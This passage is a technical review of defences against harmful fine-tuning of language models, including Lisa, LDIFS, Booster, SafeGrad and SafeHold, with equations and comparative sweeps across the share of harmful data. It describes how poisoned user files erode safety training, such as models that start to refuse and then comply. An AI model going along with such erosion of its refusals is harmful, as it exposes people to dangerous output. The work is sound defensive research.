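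Φ includes features from only some layers, because storing those from every layer would take too much memory. For the version of CLIP in the main experiments, the code collects features at five evenly spaced points, scales each set to length one and joins them into a vector of 192,000 numbers. When the penalty covered only the last layer, the model forgot more, and its features at the earlier points still moved away from the originals.

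LDIFS needs no extra data, because it computes the penalty on the inputs already used for training. When CLIP trained on satellite photographs with LDIFS, its features stayed close to the originals even on three unrelated image collections that the penalty did not cover. Plain fine-tuning on photographs of house numbers lowered accuracy on other tasks by an average of 11.1 points. With LDIFS the drop was 0.7 points, and accuracy on the house numbers was 97.0%, compared with 97.3% for plain fine-tuning.

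### LDIFS as a safety baseline

Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) later applied LDIFS to harmful fine-tuning in *Antidote*, using the aligned model as the reference w₀ and the user's file as the fine-tuning data. The paper's own defence, also called Antidote, instead removes weights after fine-tuning. With LDIFS, the provider needs alignment data to produce the aligned model, but none during the user's job. In the paper's default test, with a fifth of the SST2 examples harmful, LDIFS lowered the harmful score from 79.4 to 72.3 and task accuracy from 95.2% to 93.2%.

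That is a small gain for a method that had almost eliminated forgetting in CLIP, perhaps because the two problems differ. A model fine-tuned on satellite photographs gets worse at reading traffic signs because it no longer trains on them, not because the photographs teach it to misread them. A harmful example, by contrast, directly trains the model to give an answer that the aligned model would refuse to give. The penalty treats harmful and ordinary examples alike, so a λ high enough to stop the model learning from the harmful ones would probably also stop it learning much of the customer's task.

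A clean file, by contrast, contains no harmful prompts, so the penalty holds the features in place only on ordinary inputs. Protection then depends on the effect carrying over to harmful inputs. It did carry over between image datasets, but Mukhoti and colleagues left language models to future work. They also warn that LDIFS preserves a model's undesirable behaviour along with its knowledge, so a model that was poorly aligned before fine-tuning will stay that way.

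### Alternating between two datasets

Lisa grew out of a simpler method. If training on the user's file makes a model forget its safety training, the provider can repeat some of that training along the way. Huang and colleagues therefore look for weights that do well on both datasets:

$$\min_w\ f(w)+u(w)$$

As before, f is the loss on alignment data, while u is the loss on the user's file, including its harmful examples. Training repeats a cycle of K₁ steps on alignment data, then K₂ steps on the user's file. Huang and colleagues call the two phases states and the method bi-state optimisation. They reuse the 10,000 examples from the alignment stage, so the provider needs no new data.

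The results depended on how each cycle's steps were split between alignment data and user data. With p = 0.1 and 500 steps on each, the harmful score was 46.0, compared with 51.6 for plain SFT. With 100 alignment steps and 900 user steps, it was 48.4, a little more than half the improvement from the equal split. Even the equal split was a weak defence, since the aligned model had scored about 34 before any user training. The score stayed close to that level, at 37.3, only when alignment took 900 of every 1,000 steps.

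A provider would much rather use the 100/900 split, because it has to run the alignment steps again for every job. For a given number of steps on the user's file, an equal split doubles the length of training, while the 100/900 split adds only a ninth.

### Drift between the two states

To find out why the method weakened, Huang and colleagues compared several splits and tracked three quantities during training: the loss on alignment data, the length of the combined gradient ∇f + ∇u, and drift. The gradient length should approach zero if training is settling on a compromise between the datasets. They define drift as the distance between the weights at the end of consecutive states.

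The 900/100 split had the smallest drift and the lowest alignment loss, and its combined gradient fell almost to zero. With fewer alignment steps, the alignment loss rose and the gradient did not converge. Huang and colleagues infer that a long run on the user's file moves the weights to a point that fits that file but not the alignment data, and that a short run of alignment steps cannot move them back.

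Huang and colleagues rightly call drift only a probable reason. Changing the split changes the amount of safety training as well as the drift, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. VLGuard, another defence in the same experiments, offers some indirect support for the drift explanation. It mixes alignment examples into the user's data, so the model never trains for long without them. At p = 0.1, its harmful score was 43.9, against 49.0 for alternation at the 100/900 split, even though Huang and colleagues had matched the computation.

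### Lisa's penalty

A better test of the explanation is to keep the split fixed and reduce the drift directly. Lisa, short for "lazy safety alignment", does this by adding a penalty on the distance from the last checkpoint, meaning the weights as they stood when the other state finished. Each cycle solves two problems in turn:

$$\tilde w_{t+1}\ \text{ minimises }\ f(w)+\tfrac{\rho}{2}\,\|w-w_t\|^2$$

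$$w_{t+1}\ \text{ minimises }\ u(w)+\tfrac{\rho}{2}\,\|w-\tilde w_{t+1}\|^2$$

Here w_t is the checkpoint after the user steps of one cycle, and w̃_{t+1} is the checkpoint after the alignment steps that follow. The setting ρ controls the strength of the penalty and has nothing to do with the ρ in Vaccine. With the default settings, training runs as follows:

1. Save the weights of the aligned model as the checkpoint.
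2. Take 100 steps on alignment data, with the penalty pulling the weights towards the checkpoint.
3. Save the resulting weights as the new checkpoint.
4. Take 900 steps on the user's file, with the penalty pulling towards the new checkpoint.
5. Save the weights again and return to step 2.

The gradient of the penalty is ρ times the displacement from the checkpoint. With plain gradient descent, a step on the user's file therefore becomes

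$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\left(\nabla u(w)+\rho\,(w-\tilde w_{t+1})\right)$$

The extra term is zero when the state begins and grows as the weights move away from the checkpoint. The weights settle where the term's gradient balances the gradient of the user's loss, at a distance of ‖∇u(w)‖/ρ from the checkpoint. A larger ρ therefore reduces how far the file can move the model in one cycle.

Lisa was less sensitive to the split than alternation alone. Changing the split from 900/100 to 100/900 raised the harmful score from 35.3 to 40.9 with ρ = 1, and from 37.3 to 48.4 without the penalty. Raising ρ at the 100/900 split also reduced the drift, held down the alignment loss and brought the combined gradient close to zero. These results support the drift explanation better than the comparison of splits did, but they do not prove it, because the penalty also limits everything else the model learns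 from the file, including its harmful content.

One result suggests that this restraint accounts for much of the protection. When Huang and colleagues kept the penalty but took no alignment steps, the harmful score was 32.0, lower than with any of the splits, but task accuracy fell from 95.1% at the default split to 86.0%. They think the penalty then keeps the weights near the aligned model, which is safe but has not learnt the task. If so, the alignment steps may be useful mainly because they let the reference move, so that the model can learn more without losing as much safety.

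The penalty itself adds little overhead. A thousand training steps took 8.3% longer than with plain SFT and needed about 3 gigabytes more memory, mostly for the saved checkpoint. The overhead depends on the number of trainable weights, which LoRA keeps small, not on the size of the user's file.

### What the convergence theorem requires

Huang and colleagues also prove that Lisa's training converges if ρ is larger than L, the smoothness constant of the two losses. Moving the weights by a distance d changes the gradient of f or u by at most L times d. This condition means that the pull towards the checkpoint is stronger than the sharpest curvature of either loss.

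The proof tracks a single quantity, which combines both losses and the gap between the two checkpoints:

$$D_t=f(\tilde w_t)+u(w_t)+\frac{\rho}{2}\|\tilde w_t-w_t\|^2$$

Each cycle lowers D by at least (ρ − L)/2 times the sum of the squared distances that the two checkpoints have moved since the previous cycle. If ρ is above L, every movement lowers D. The losses have a lower bound, so D cannot fall without limit, and the movements must shrink towards zero.

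The final step uses the balance between gradient and pull. At the exact solution of each problem, the gradient of the loss cancels the pull towards the checkpoint. Adding the two conditions gives

$$\nabla f(\tilde w_{t+1})+\nabla u(w_{t+1})=-\rho\,(w_{t+1}-w_t)$$

Once the checkpoints stop moving from cycle to cycle, the right-hand side is zero and the gradients on the two datasets cancel. How quickly this happens depends on the shape of the losses. In the theorem's best case it takes a finite number of cycles, and in the worst case the combined gradient shrinks more and more slowly.

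Real training only roughly meets the theorem's conditions. The proof assumes that each state solves its problem exactly, whereas Lisa takes only 100 or 900 steps in each state. It also assumes that some sequence of checkpoints converges. A provider cannot readily calculate L for a model with billions of weights, so it cannot easily check that ρ = 1 is large enough. The two gradients also belong to different checkpoints, which can remain ‖∇u(w)‖/ρ apart even at the end, so the cancellation may not hold exactly for the single model that the provider deploys.

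The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the model refuses harmful requests. The user's loss u includes the harmful examples, so a point where the two gradients cancel is a compromise between refusing and complying. Training could therefore converge to a model with a high harmful score.

### How strong to make the penalty

The experiments are a better guide to ρ than the theorem is. Huang and colleagues varied it on SST2 with p = 0.1 and the 100/900 split:

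| ρ | Harmful score | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.0 | 95.4 |
| 0.01 | 50.0 | 95.9 |
| 0.1 | 47.4 | 96.3 |
| 0.5 | 41.7 | 95.9 |
| 1 | 40.9 | 95.1 |
| 5 | 37.1 | 94.6 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 94.5 |

Raising ρ from 0 to 10 lowered the harmful score from 49.0 to 36.3 and accuracy by less than one point. Differences of about a point probably mean little, since the same paper reports both 40.2 and 40.9 for the default setting. The score at ρ = 10 is only about two points above that of the aligned model before user training, so the penalty prevented most of the damage. It could hardly do more, because it works by keeping the model near where it started. With a very large ρ, user training would leave the aligned model almost unchanged, and that model had almost no accuracy on SST2.

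Results on SST2 understate how much this protection can reduce accuracy, because a model needs to change very little to learn that task. On GSM8K, Lisa with its default settings lowered the accuracy of Llama2-7B from 22.1% to 17.9% and that of OPT-2.7B from 6.6% to 2.4%, but raised that of Mistral-7B from 24.3% to 28.0%. The harmful score fell by at least ten points in all three cases. A provider would therefore have to tune ρ on tasks like its customers', because a value that suits sentiment classification may be too strict for mathematics.

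### Fixed and moving references

LDIFS compares the model with one fixed aligned model throughout training, while Lisa replaces its reference twice in every cycle. This difference makes the two methods fail in different ways.

With a fixed reference, training penalises a large departure from the aligned model as heavily at the end as at the beginning. This protects against slow change, but it also penalises changes that the customer's task needs. EWC, the older method whose accuracy on SST2 fell below 12%, is an extreme case. The version that Huang and colleagues tested penalises distance from the fixed aligned weights throughout training. LDIFS also has a fixed reference but kept accuracy above 93% on SST2, perhaps because constraining features leaves the weights more freedom. The tests used different settings and penalty strengths, so this is only a possible explanation.

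Lisa's penalty drops to zero at every switch, so the model can end up far from the aligned model after many short moves, none of which incurs a large penalty. This gives it room to learn the task, but only the alignment steps keep the overall movement in a safe direction. If the alignment data covers some kinds of harm poorly, the moving reference gives little protection against them.

The methods also suit providers with different resources. LDIFS needs no alignment data during the user's job, but it has to compute features with both the current and the original model for each batch. Lisa needs alignment data for every job, but it doesn't have to run the reference model because it compares weights.

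### Giving each example its own weight

LDIFS and Lisa restrain harmful and ordinary examples equally. Later methods try to be more selective. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, introduced Bayesian Data Scheduler, which learns how much each user example should count while the model trains. Every example i has a score a_i, and a softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

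$$\sigma_i=\frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

Each cycle trains the model on alignment data and on the weighted user examples, and then adjusts the scores. If ℓ_i is the current loss on example i, its score changes in proportion to

$$-\sigma_i\left(\ell_i-\sum_k\sigma_k\ell_k\right)$$

The sum is the weighted average loss on the user's file. An example's weight falls if its loss is above this average and rises if its loss is below it. The alignment data makes harmful answers improbable, so harmful examples tend to have high losses. Their weights fall, the model learns less from them, and their losses stay high. Hu and colleagues infer the weights using Bayesian statistics, so the full method also includes prior assumptions about the weights and adds random noise to the updates.

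Comparing each example with the average is essential. When Hu and colleagues tried simpler formulas in which each weight depended only on its own example's loss, all the weights fell together, and the model stayed safe but barely learnt the user's task.

Unlike Booster, the scheduler needs no harmful examples from the provider and no simulated attack. On Llama2-7B with SST2 and p = 0.1, the harmful score was 1.2, against 23.7 for Lisa and 33.7 for plain SFT, and it stayed below 2 even when every example in the user's file was harmful. In that case, the alignment data that the model trains on at the same time presumably helps keep the score low. The weights cannot fully explain the result because they always sum to one, so some harmful examples must keep some weight.

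High loss is also an imperfect sign of harm. A harmless example may have a high loss because it is difficult or unusual, and a customer may have included it for that reason. Accuracy did not fall in the tests, but these used standard public datasets in which the harmless examples resemble one another.

### Removing the conflicting part of a gradient

Gradient surgery works on the direction of each update and does not need to judge individual examples. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, compute one gradient on a batch from the user's file and another on a batch of alignment data. If the two point in partly opposite directions, a step that helps with the user's file will increase the alignment loss. SafeGrad then removes the opposing part. With g for the user gradient and v for the alignment gradient, the corrected user gradient is

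$$g-\frac{g\cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\,v$$

Suppose the alignment gradient is (0, 1) and the user gradient is (3, −2). The −2 opposes the alignment gradient, so SafeGrad removes it, which gives a corrected user gradient of (3, 0). If the gradients do not conflict, SafeGrad does not change the user gradient. In both cases it then adds the alignment gradient, multiplied by a setting that is 1 by default, and updates the model.

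The conflict seems to come from harmful data. Yi and colleagues measured the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. It was 0.02 for a clean file and fell steadily as the share of harmful data rose, reaching −0.16 for a wholly harmful file. Even then, SafeGrad removes a component only about a sixth as long as the gradient. Most of a harmful batch's gradient does not directly oppose the alignment gradient, so the correction cannot by itself guarantee safety on prompts unlike those in the alignment data.

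SafeGrad also changes the alignment loss. It penalises differences between the current model's word probabilities and those of the frozen aligned model, measured by KL divergence, instead of training on set refusals. Like LDIFS, it uses a fixed reference, but it applies this to the model's output on alignment prompts. The change made a large difference when alignment data was scarce. With ten alignment examples, the harmful score was 4.6 with the KL loss and 31.5 with the ordinary one.

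The extra safety comes at a price. For a 1,000-step job with a fifth of the file harmful, Yi and colleagues multiplied memory by time and reported these costs:

| Method | Cost (gigabyte-hours) | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7.3 | 54.1 |
| Lisa | 18.3 | 43.3 |
| SafeGrad with the ordinary alignment loss | 14.4 | 11.7 |
| SafeGrad with the KL loss | 27.7 | 4.4 |

Lisa does badly here on both measures, but neither result is strong evidence against it. Every defence that needed alignment data got 100 examples, while the original Lisa experiments used 10,000. The 150% overhead relative to SFT is also hard to reconcile with the original time and memory measurements, which together imply about 15%. The two groups may have counted the alignment steps differently.

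### Protecting the whole refusal

SafeHold, a defence from November 2026, is meant for models that write code, which could produce working malware if they stopped refusing harmful requests. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases the defence on two observations about three models fine-tuned on 300 harmful examples. A simple classifier could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly using the models' features, yet the models complied with more than 96% of the harmful requests in one test. A model can therefore have features that distinguish harmful requests and still fail to refuse them, which is a reason for caution about defences that work only on features.

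They also observed that a model can begin to refuse and then comply. In a test of one fine-tuned model, 32 requests had at least a 90% probability of getting an answer that opened with a refusal. The model still went on to produce harmful content for 22 of them.

SafeHold therefore adds two terms to the loss on the user's file:

$$L=L_{\text{user}}+0.6\,L_{\text{anchor}}+1.0\,L_{\text{refusal}}$$

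Both terms use the same eight harmful prompts, which the provider chooses before it sees the user's file. The anchor term keeps the probabilities for the first token of the answer close to those of the frozen aligned model. The refusal term is the ordinary training loss on a complete two-sentence refusal. The provider computes both terms at every update, so the model never trains on the user's data alone, whereas in Lisa it does so for 900 steps at a time. SafeHold does not sort the user's examples, weight them or edit their gradients.

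Tian and colleagues fine-tuned five models on wholly harmful data for 600 updates, then tested them on three sets of requests for malicious code. The average attack success rate, the share of answers that a language model judged harmful, was 95% with no defence, 47% with Lisa and 23% with SafeHold. The original aligned models had scored 52%, so SafeHold made them safer than they had been before fine-tuning. The SafeHold models also fully refused fewer harmless requests than the original models, 2.7% compared with 4.3%, so the improvement did not come from refusing everything.

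Lisa's figure partly reflects damage to the model rather than safety, because the researchers counted unusable answers as failed attacks. After training with Lisa, Mistral-7B solved none of 164 ordinary programming problems and often repeated a single word.

SafeHold needed both of its terms. The average attack success rate was 72% with the anchor term alone and 43% with the refusal term alone. The results also depended on the refusal term's weight. On DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the attack success rate was 35% with the default weight of 1.0, 70% with 0.5 and 59% with 2.0. The default was the best of the three values for all five models, but on the same benchmarks that produced the main results, so a provider with a different model or different customers should expect to tune the weight again.

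## Testing the defences as the harmful share of user data rises

A provider rarely knows how much harmful material a customer's file contains, so a defence has to work across a range of harmful ratios. Researchers test this with a sweep, training the same model on a series of files that differ only in the harmful ratio, p, and measuring the harmful score after each run. In sweeps published between 2024 and 2026, Vaccine and RepNoise lost most or all of their advantage over an undefended model by the time a fifth of the file was harmful. Booster, Lisa and LDIFS kept some protection at higher ratios, but also weakened.

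### How to run a fair sweep

A provider chooses a defence's settings before it knows p, so those settings should stay the same at every value of p tested. Picking the best λ or ρ for each ratio would give the defence an advantage it would not have in deployment. The learning rate, number of epochs, batch size and file size should also stay fixed.

When the file size is fixed, harmful examples replace examples of the customer's task. In a file of 5,000 examples, raising p from 0 to 0.5 adds 2,500 harmful examples and removes 2,500 task examples. Task accuracy may then fall just because the model has fewer task examples to learn from. An undefended model trained on the same files shows how much of the fall would have happened without the defence. At p = 1 the file contains no task examples, so accuracy no longer measures whether the model learnt the task from the file. Reports of a sweep should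 also give the file size, n, because p = 0.05 means 250 harmful examples in a file of 5,000 but only 50 in a file of 1,000.

The sweep needs a clean file (p = 0) to separate the effect of the harmful examples from that of fine-tuning itself. The clean run also shows the defence's drawbacks for customers whose data is harmless. Huang and colleagues ran a stricter version using a subset of Alpaca that other researchers had identified as especially damaging to safety. The harmful score rose only from 33.9 to 34.6 with SFT and from 28.5 to 30.3 with Vaccine, and it did not change with Lisa.

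The ratios of harmful data tested should cover the range in which the undefended model is still getting worse. Results at ratios where its score has already levelled off don't show how well a defence works against a small amount of harmful data.

Every score is also an estimate. With 1,000 test prompts and a harmful score near 50, the choice of prompts alone gives a 95% margin of error of about three points either way. The order of the training data and the choice of harmful examples add more variation. In the Lisa experiments, Huang and colleagues report a score of 51.6 for SFT at p = 0.1 in one table and 46.2 in another, apparently with the same settings. A lead of two or three points in a single run is therefore very weak evidence that one defence is better, so a good sweep repeats each ratio with several seeds.

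Because the starting scores differ so much between papers, it helps to calculate how much of the damage a defence prevented. If H(p) is the harmful score after training on a file with harmful ratio p, the share prevented is

$$1-\frac{H_{\text{defended}}(p)-H_{\text{defended}}(0)}{H_{\text{SFT}}(p)-H_{\text{SFT}}(0)}$$

A value of 1 means the harmful examples had no effect on the defended model, and 0 means its score rose as much as the undefended model's. The measure does not reflect whether the defended model started out safer, so it should be reported alongside the raw scores and task accuracy.

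### Sweeps on files of 5,000 examples

The August 2024 preprint of *Antidote* has the harshest of these sweeps. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on 5,000 SST2 examples for 20 epochs at a learning rate of 0.0001, ten times the rate in the other SST2 and GSM8K sweeps described here. The first five columns of figures are harmful scores.

| Defence | p = 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Task accuracy at p = 0.5 (%) |
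|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.3 | 76.7 | 79.0 | 79.4 | 80.2 | 93.7 |
| RepNoise | 42.4 | 79.2 | 79.5 | 77.9 | 82.6 | 94.6 |
| Vaccine | 44.8 | 80.2 | 80.0 | 81.5 | 81.9 | 94.0 |
| Lisa | 53.0 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 68.2 | 72.1 | 91.2 |
| LDIFS | 51.7 | 67.7 | 68.8 | 72.3 | 71.8 | 94.0 |

On clean files, RepNoise and Vaccine left the model 9.9 and 7.5 points safer than SFT did. With 5% harmful data, both scored slightly worse than SFT, and they stayed within four points of it at every higher ratio. Those differences are too small to show that the hardening made the model less safe, but it no longer provided a benefit.

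Lisa and LDIFS did better, though Lisa's advantage shrank quickly. Lisa prevented about two-thirds of the damage at p = 0.05 and one-third at p = 0.5, while LDIFS prevented about a third and just over a quarter. Lisa was nearly seven points safer than LDIFS at p = 0.05, but the two were level at p = 0.5, where Lisa also had the lowest task accuracy. Antidote, which repairs the model after fine-tuning, had the lowest score from p = 0.1 upwards. Its score rose only from 61.2 at p = 0.05 to 64.5 at p = 0.5.

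One weakness of this sweep is that the undefended model already scored 52.3 on a clean file, which left a range of only 28 points in which to see damage. The clean SST2 examples probably did not cause that high score, because Huang and colleagues found a similar one in a related test on GSM8K with p = 0.2. They used a learning rate a thousand times lower, and the model still scored 52.8 although it hardly learnt the task. The aligned model was therefore probably giving harmful answers to about half the test prompts before user training began.

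The ratios are also too far apart at the low end. Seven-eighths of the undefended model's total rise had already happened by p = 0.05, and the sweep gives no information about files with 1% or 2% harmful data, which may be typical of careless customers.

For *Lisa*, also from 2024, Huang and colleagues used the same base model, task and file size with a learning rate of 0.00001, and raised p all the way to 1. These are the harmful scores:

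| Defence | p = 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 34.6 | 49.1 | 51.6 | 53.6 | 52.2 | 51.7 | 53.2 | 52.6 |
| Vaccine | 26.6 | 48.5 | 52.7 | 53.0 | 51.4 | 52.5 | 52.6 | 53.4 |
| Lisa | 34.9 | 36.6 | 40.2 | 43.6 | 44.4 | 45.1 | 45.3 | 44.1 |

Vaccine was eight points safer than SFT when the user data was clean, 0.6 points safer when 5% of the data was harmful, and no safer at 10% or more. Lisa's score stayed between 40 and 46 as the harmful share rose from 10% to 100%. Lisa prevented 88% of the damage when the share was 5% and about half when it was 100%.

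Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned a model that had never had safety training. With 30% harmful data it scored 53.5, almost the same as the aligned model's score with SFT (53.6) or Vaccine (53.0). By this measure, harmful fine-tuning had removed the entire effect of safety training.

The same unaligned model scored only 24.1 after training on clean data, lower than any of the aligned models. It had trained only on sentiment labels, so it may have answered harmful prompts with a label or something equally useless. If so, a low score after training on clean data does not always mean that the model refuses.

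Task accuracy stayed high until harmful examples made up half the file. At p = 0.9, with 500 SST2 examples left, it was 89.7% for SFT and 88.1% for Lisa. Vaccine's accuracy was erratic, at 81.9% for p = 0.5, 67.8% for p = 0.7 and 82.1% for p = 0.9. The file at p = 0.7 contained more task data than the one at p = 0.9, which should not make the model worse at the task, so the low figure probably reflects variation between runs.

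#### What kept Lisa's score down

Lisa's resistance to higher harmful ratios seems to come mainly from its distance penalty. When Huang and colleagues alternated between the two datasets without the penalty, the harmful score rose from 34.3 on clean data to 50.6 at p = 0.3. With the penalty and no alignment steps, it rose only from 31.4 to 34.1, but this version learnt less of the customer's task than full Lisa at every ratio.

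Huang and colleagues conclude that hardening the base model is not enough by itself, because a sufficiently harmful file can still overcome it, though their sweep tests this only for Vaccine. The same experiments suggest that hardening can help when the provider restrains the later training. Vaccine's initial advantage disappeared under plain SFT but largely persisted under Lisa. Vaccine followed by Lisa scored 27.9 on clean data and 36.2 at p = 0.2, compared with 34.9 and 42.6 for Lisa alone.

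#### Filtering before training

A provider can also try to lower p before training begins. In another sweep, Huang and colleagues used a moderation model to remove harmful examples from the file, but it missed 7.7% of them. If a file of 5,000 examples started with 4,000 harmful ones, this filter would leave about 300 of them. If it also kept all 1,000 ordinary examples, p would fall from 0.8 to about 0.24.

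After filtering, the harmful score with SFT rose from 35.0 when the original harmful ratio was 0.1 to 43.2 when it was 0.8. With Lisa, the score stayed between 33.7 and 35.5, even when the original file was entirely harmful. These results probably overstate how well filtering works, because the same moderation model filtered the training data and graded the answers. If that model fails to detect a kind of harm, examples of it pass the filter and the resulting answers are not counted as harmful.

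### Sweeps on files of 1,000 examples

*Booster* (Huang and colleagues, September 2024) used smaller datasets and a much safer aligned model. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on 1,000 SST2 examples for 20 epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001. The table gives the harmful scores, with task accuracy averaged over the five ratios.

| Defence | p = 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | Average task accuracy (%) |
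|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.3 | 21.9 | 33.7 | 49.3 | 61.7 | 90.4 |
| RepNoise | 1.2 | 20.7 | 32.1 | 45.6 | 55.5 | 92.4 |
| Vaccine | 1.3 | 12.1 | 28.3 | 44.1 | 55.2 | 92.9 |
| Lisa | 0.9 | 14.5 | 23.7 | 31.2 | 39.1 | 91.1 |
| Booster | 1.9 | 4.8 | 8.3 | 14.2 | 25.5 | 93.0 |

The undefended score rises steadily in this sweep, so differences between the defences are clearer than in the two sweeps with larger files. Vaccine scored 9.8 points below SFT at 5% harmful data and 6.5 points below it at 20%. RepNoise made little difference at lower ratios and gave only a small gain at higher ones.

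Booster had the lowest score at every ratio above zero, but its score rose by more at each step (2.9, 3.5, 5.9 and then 11.3 points). Its lead over Lisa peaked at 17.0 points at p = 0.15 and fell to 13.6 at p = 0.2. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Booster weakens with more harmful data and call this a common weakness of alignment-stage defences.

With SFT, task accuracy was oddly lower on a clean file (81.5%) than when 5% of the file was harmful (91.7%). Huang and colleagues think the safety training had made the model too ready to refuse harmless questions. Hu and colleagues suggest that the harmful examples acted as counterexamples and made the model more willing to answer. A provider that looked only at accuracy would have preferred the model trained on the partly harmful file.

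#### Booster at higher ratios

The Booster sweep stops at 20%, just as the score is rising fastest. In October 2025, Hu and colleagues tested Booster at higher ratios as a comparison for their Bayesian Data Scheduler. Their figures up to p = 0.2 are identical to those in the Booster paper, so they are apparently a reprint and not a replication, but the later ones are new:

| Defence | p = 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
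|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | 40.6 | 68.4 | 77.2 | 76.9 | 77.5 | 76.3 | 75.9 | 76.6 |
| Bayesian Data Scheduler | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Booster's score more than doubled between p = 0.2 and p = 0.4 and then levelled off. Task accuracy stayed above 91% as long as the file contained any SST2 examples, so it did not reveal this increase.

Hu and colleagues did not include SFT or Lisa at these ratios, so it is uncertain whether Booster still helps at all when half the file is harmful. It probably doesn't help much, since undefended models in the Booster experiments also levelled off at about 75 when the files were larger.

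### When Booster and Lisa change places

On SST2, Booster beat Lisa at every ratio above zero in the published range, but the order is different on mathematics problems. In *Antibody*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama2-7B on 1,000 GSM8K examples for 20 epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001. This sweep is more reliable than the earlier ones because they averaged the results over three seeds. The table again shows harmful scores and average task accuracy, rounded to one decimal place.

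| Defence | p = 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.25 | Average task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.1 | 10.7 | 15.6 | 19.1 | 23.9 | 27.9 | 11.3 |
| Vaccine | 1.3 | 7.2 | 13.1 | 19.6 | 23.6 | 29.3 | 11.9 |
| Lisa | 1.0 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 9.4 |
| Booster | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 5.1 | 9.1 | 13.5 | 16.2 |
| Antibody | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 15.1 |

Booster was safer than Lisa when 5% or 10% of the user data was harmful, and Lisa was safer from 15% upwards. The evidence is stronger for Lisa's lead than for Booster's. On the 699 harmful test prompts, runs at 10% averaged about 20 harmful answers with Booster and 27 with Lisa. At 25%, the averages were about 94 and 57.

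Lisa's greater safety came with lower task accuracy. At p = 0.25, Booster solved 15.7% of the mathematics problems, SFT 10.5% and Lisa 9.2%. A provider whose customers need the model to learn mathematics might still prefer Booster, especially if it expects few harmful examples.

The share of damage prevented, calculated from the unrounded scores, helps to explain why the order changes:

| Sweep | Defence | Share prevented at p = 0.05 | Share prevented at the highest ratio |
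|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, up to p = 0.2 (Huang and colleagues) | Booster | 86% | 61% |
| SST2, up to p = 0.2 (Huang and colleagues) | Lisa | 34% | 37% |
| GSM8K, up to p = 0.25 (Nguyen and colleagues) | Booster | 96% | 53% |
| GSM8K, up to p = 0.25 (Nguyen and colleagues) | Lisa | 76% | 72% |

In both sweeps, Booster prevented nearly all the damage at first but less as p rose, while Lisa prevented a fairly constant share. Lisa's share was much larger on GSM8K, so Booster fell behind sooner there. Lisa may also overtake Booster on SST2 above p = 0.2, where Booster's score rises steeply, but none of these sweeps tested both methods in that range. In both sweeps with 5,000 examples, however, Lisa's share fell sharply.

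The customer's task and the base model affect the order as much as the harmful ratio does. Nguyen and colleagues also compared the two methods at a fixed ratio of 0.2:

| Base model and task | Booster | Lisa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, SST2 | 14.3 | 22.9 |
| Llama2-7B, AGNEWS | 15.9 | 20.9 |
| Llama2-7B, GSM8K | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| Llama2-7B, AlpacaEval | 36.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen2-7B, GSM8K | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| Gemma2-9B, GSM8K | 22.1 | 13.0 |

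Booster did better on the two classification tasks, and Lisa did much better on open-ended instructions. On GSM8K, which method did better depended on the base model. The ratio of harmful data at which one method overtakes the other also varies. In the Booster experiments, Lisa was already slightly ahead on GSM8K at p = 0.1, scoring 5.1 to Booster's 6.4 (lower is better). There is therefore no single ratio at which a provider should switch from one method to the other.

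#### A partial replication

The SST2 result at p = 0.2 is a rough check on the Booster paper, because Nguyen and colleagues used the same base model, file size, learning rate and number of epochs. The absolute scores are far apart, with SFT at 61.7 in the Booster paper and 36.3 in the later one. Nguyen and colleagues used a batch size of 16 instead of 10, which gives about 1,250 training steps instead of 2,000, and they tested the models on a different set of prompts.

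The relative results agree much better. Lisa's score was 63% of the undefended score in both papers, and Booster's was 41% in the Booster paper and 39% in the later one. Vaccine's was 89% in the Booster paper but 122% in the later one, where it left the model more harmful than SFT did. The replication supports the claims for Booster and Lisa on this task, but not the modest gain the Booster paper found for Vaccine.

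### A sweep on a newer model

Most of these experiments start with a model without safety training and align it on a few thousand examples. In August 2025, Yi and colleagues instead started with Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model that already has safety training. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 SST2 examples for 10 epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001 and graded the answers with Llama Guard 3, a different moderation model.

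The comparison covers SafeGrad, Lisa and several other fine-tuning-stage defences. SafeInstr mixes safety examples into the user's file. PTST leaves the safety instructions out of the system prompt during training and restores them when the model is in use. The sweep does not include a file with no harmful data.

| Defence | p = 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 34.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 | 54.1 | 53.8 |
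| Lisa | 13.1 | 26.8 | 36.5 | 43.3 | 44.5 |
| SafeInstr | 3.1 | 16.7 | 24.2 | 32.7 | 37.5 |
| PTST | 3.7 | 7.3 | 13.6 | 14.2 | 19.7 |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

Despite Google's safety training, the undefended model gave harmful answers to half the test prompts once a tenth of the user's training file was harmful. Lisa's advantage over SFT fell from 21.8 points to 9.3 as the harmful share p rose from 0.05 to 0.25, so a defence applied during user training can also weaken quickly. Task accuracy stayed between 93% and 95% for all five methods.

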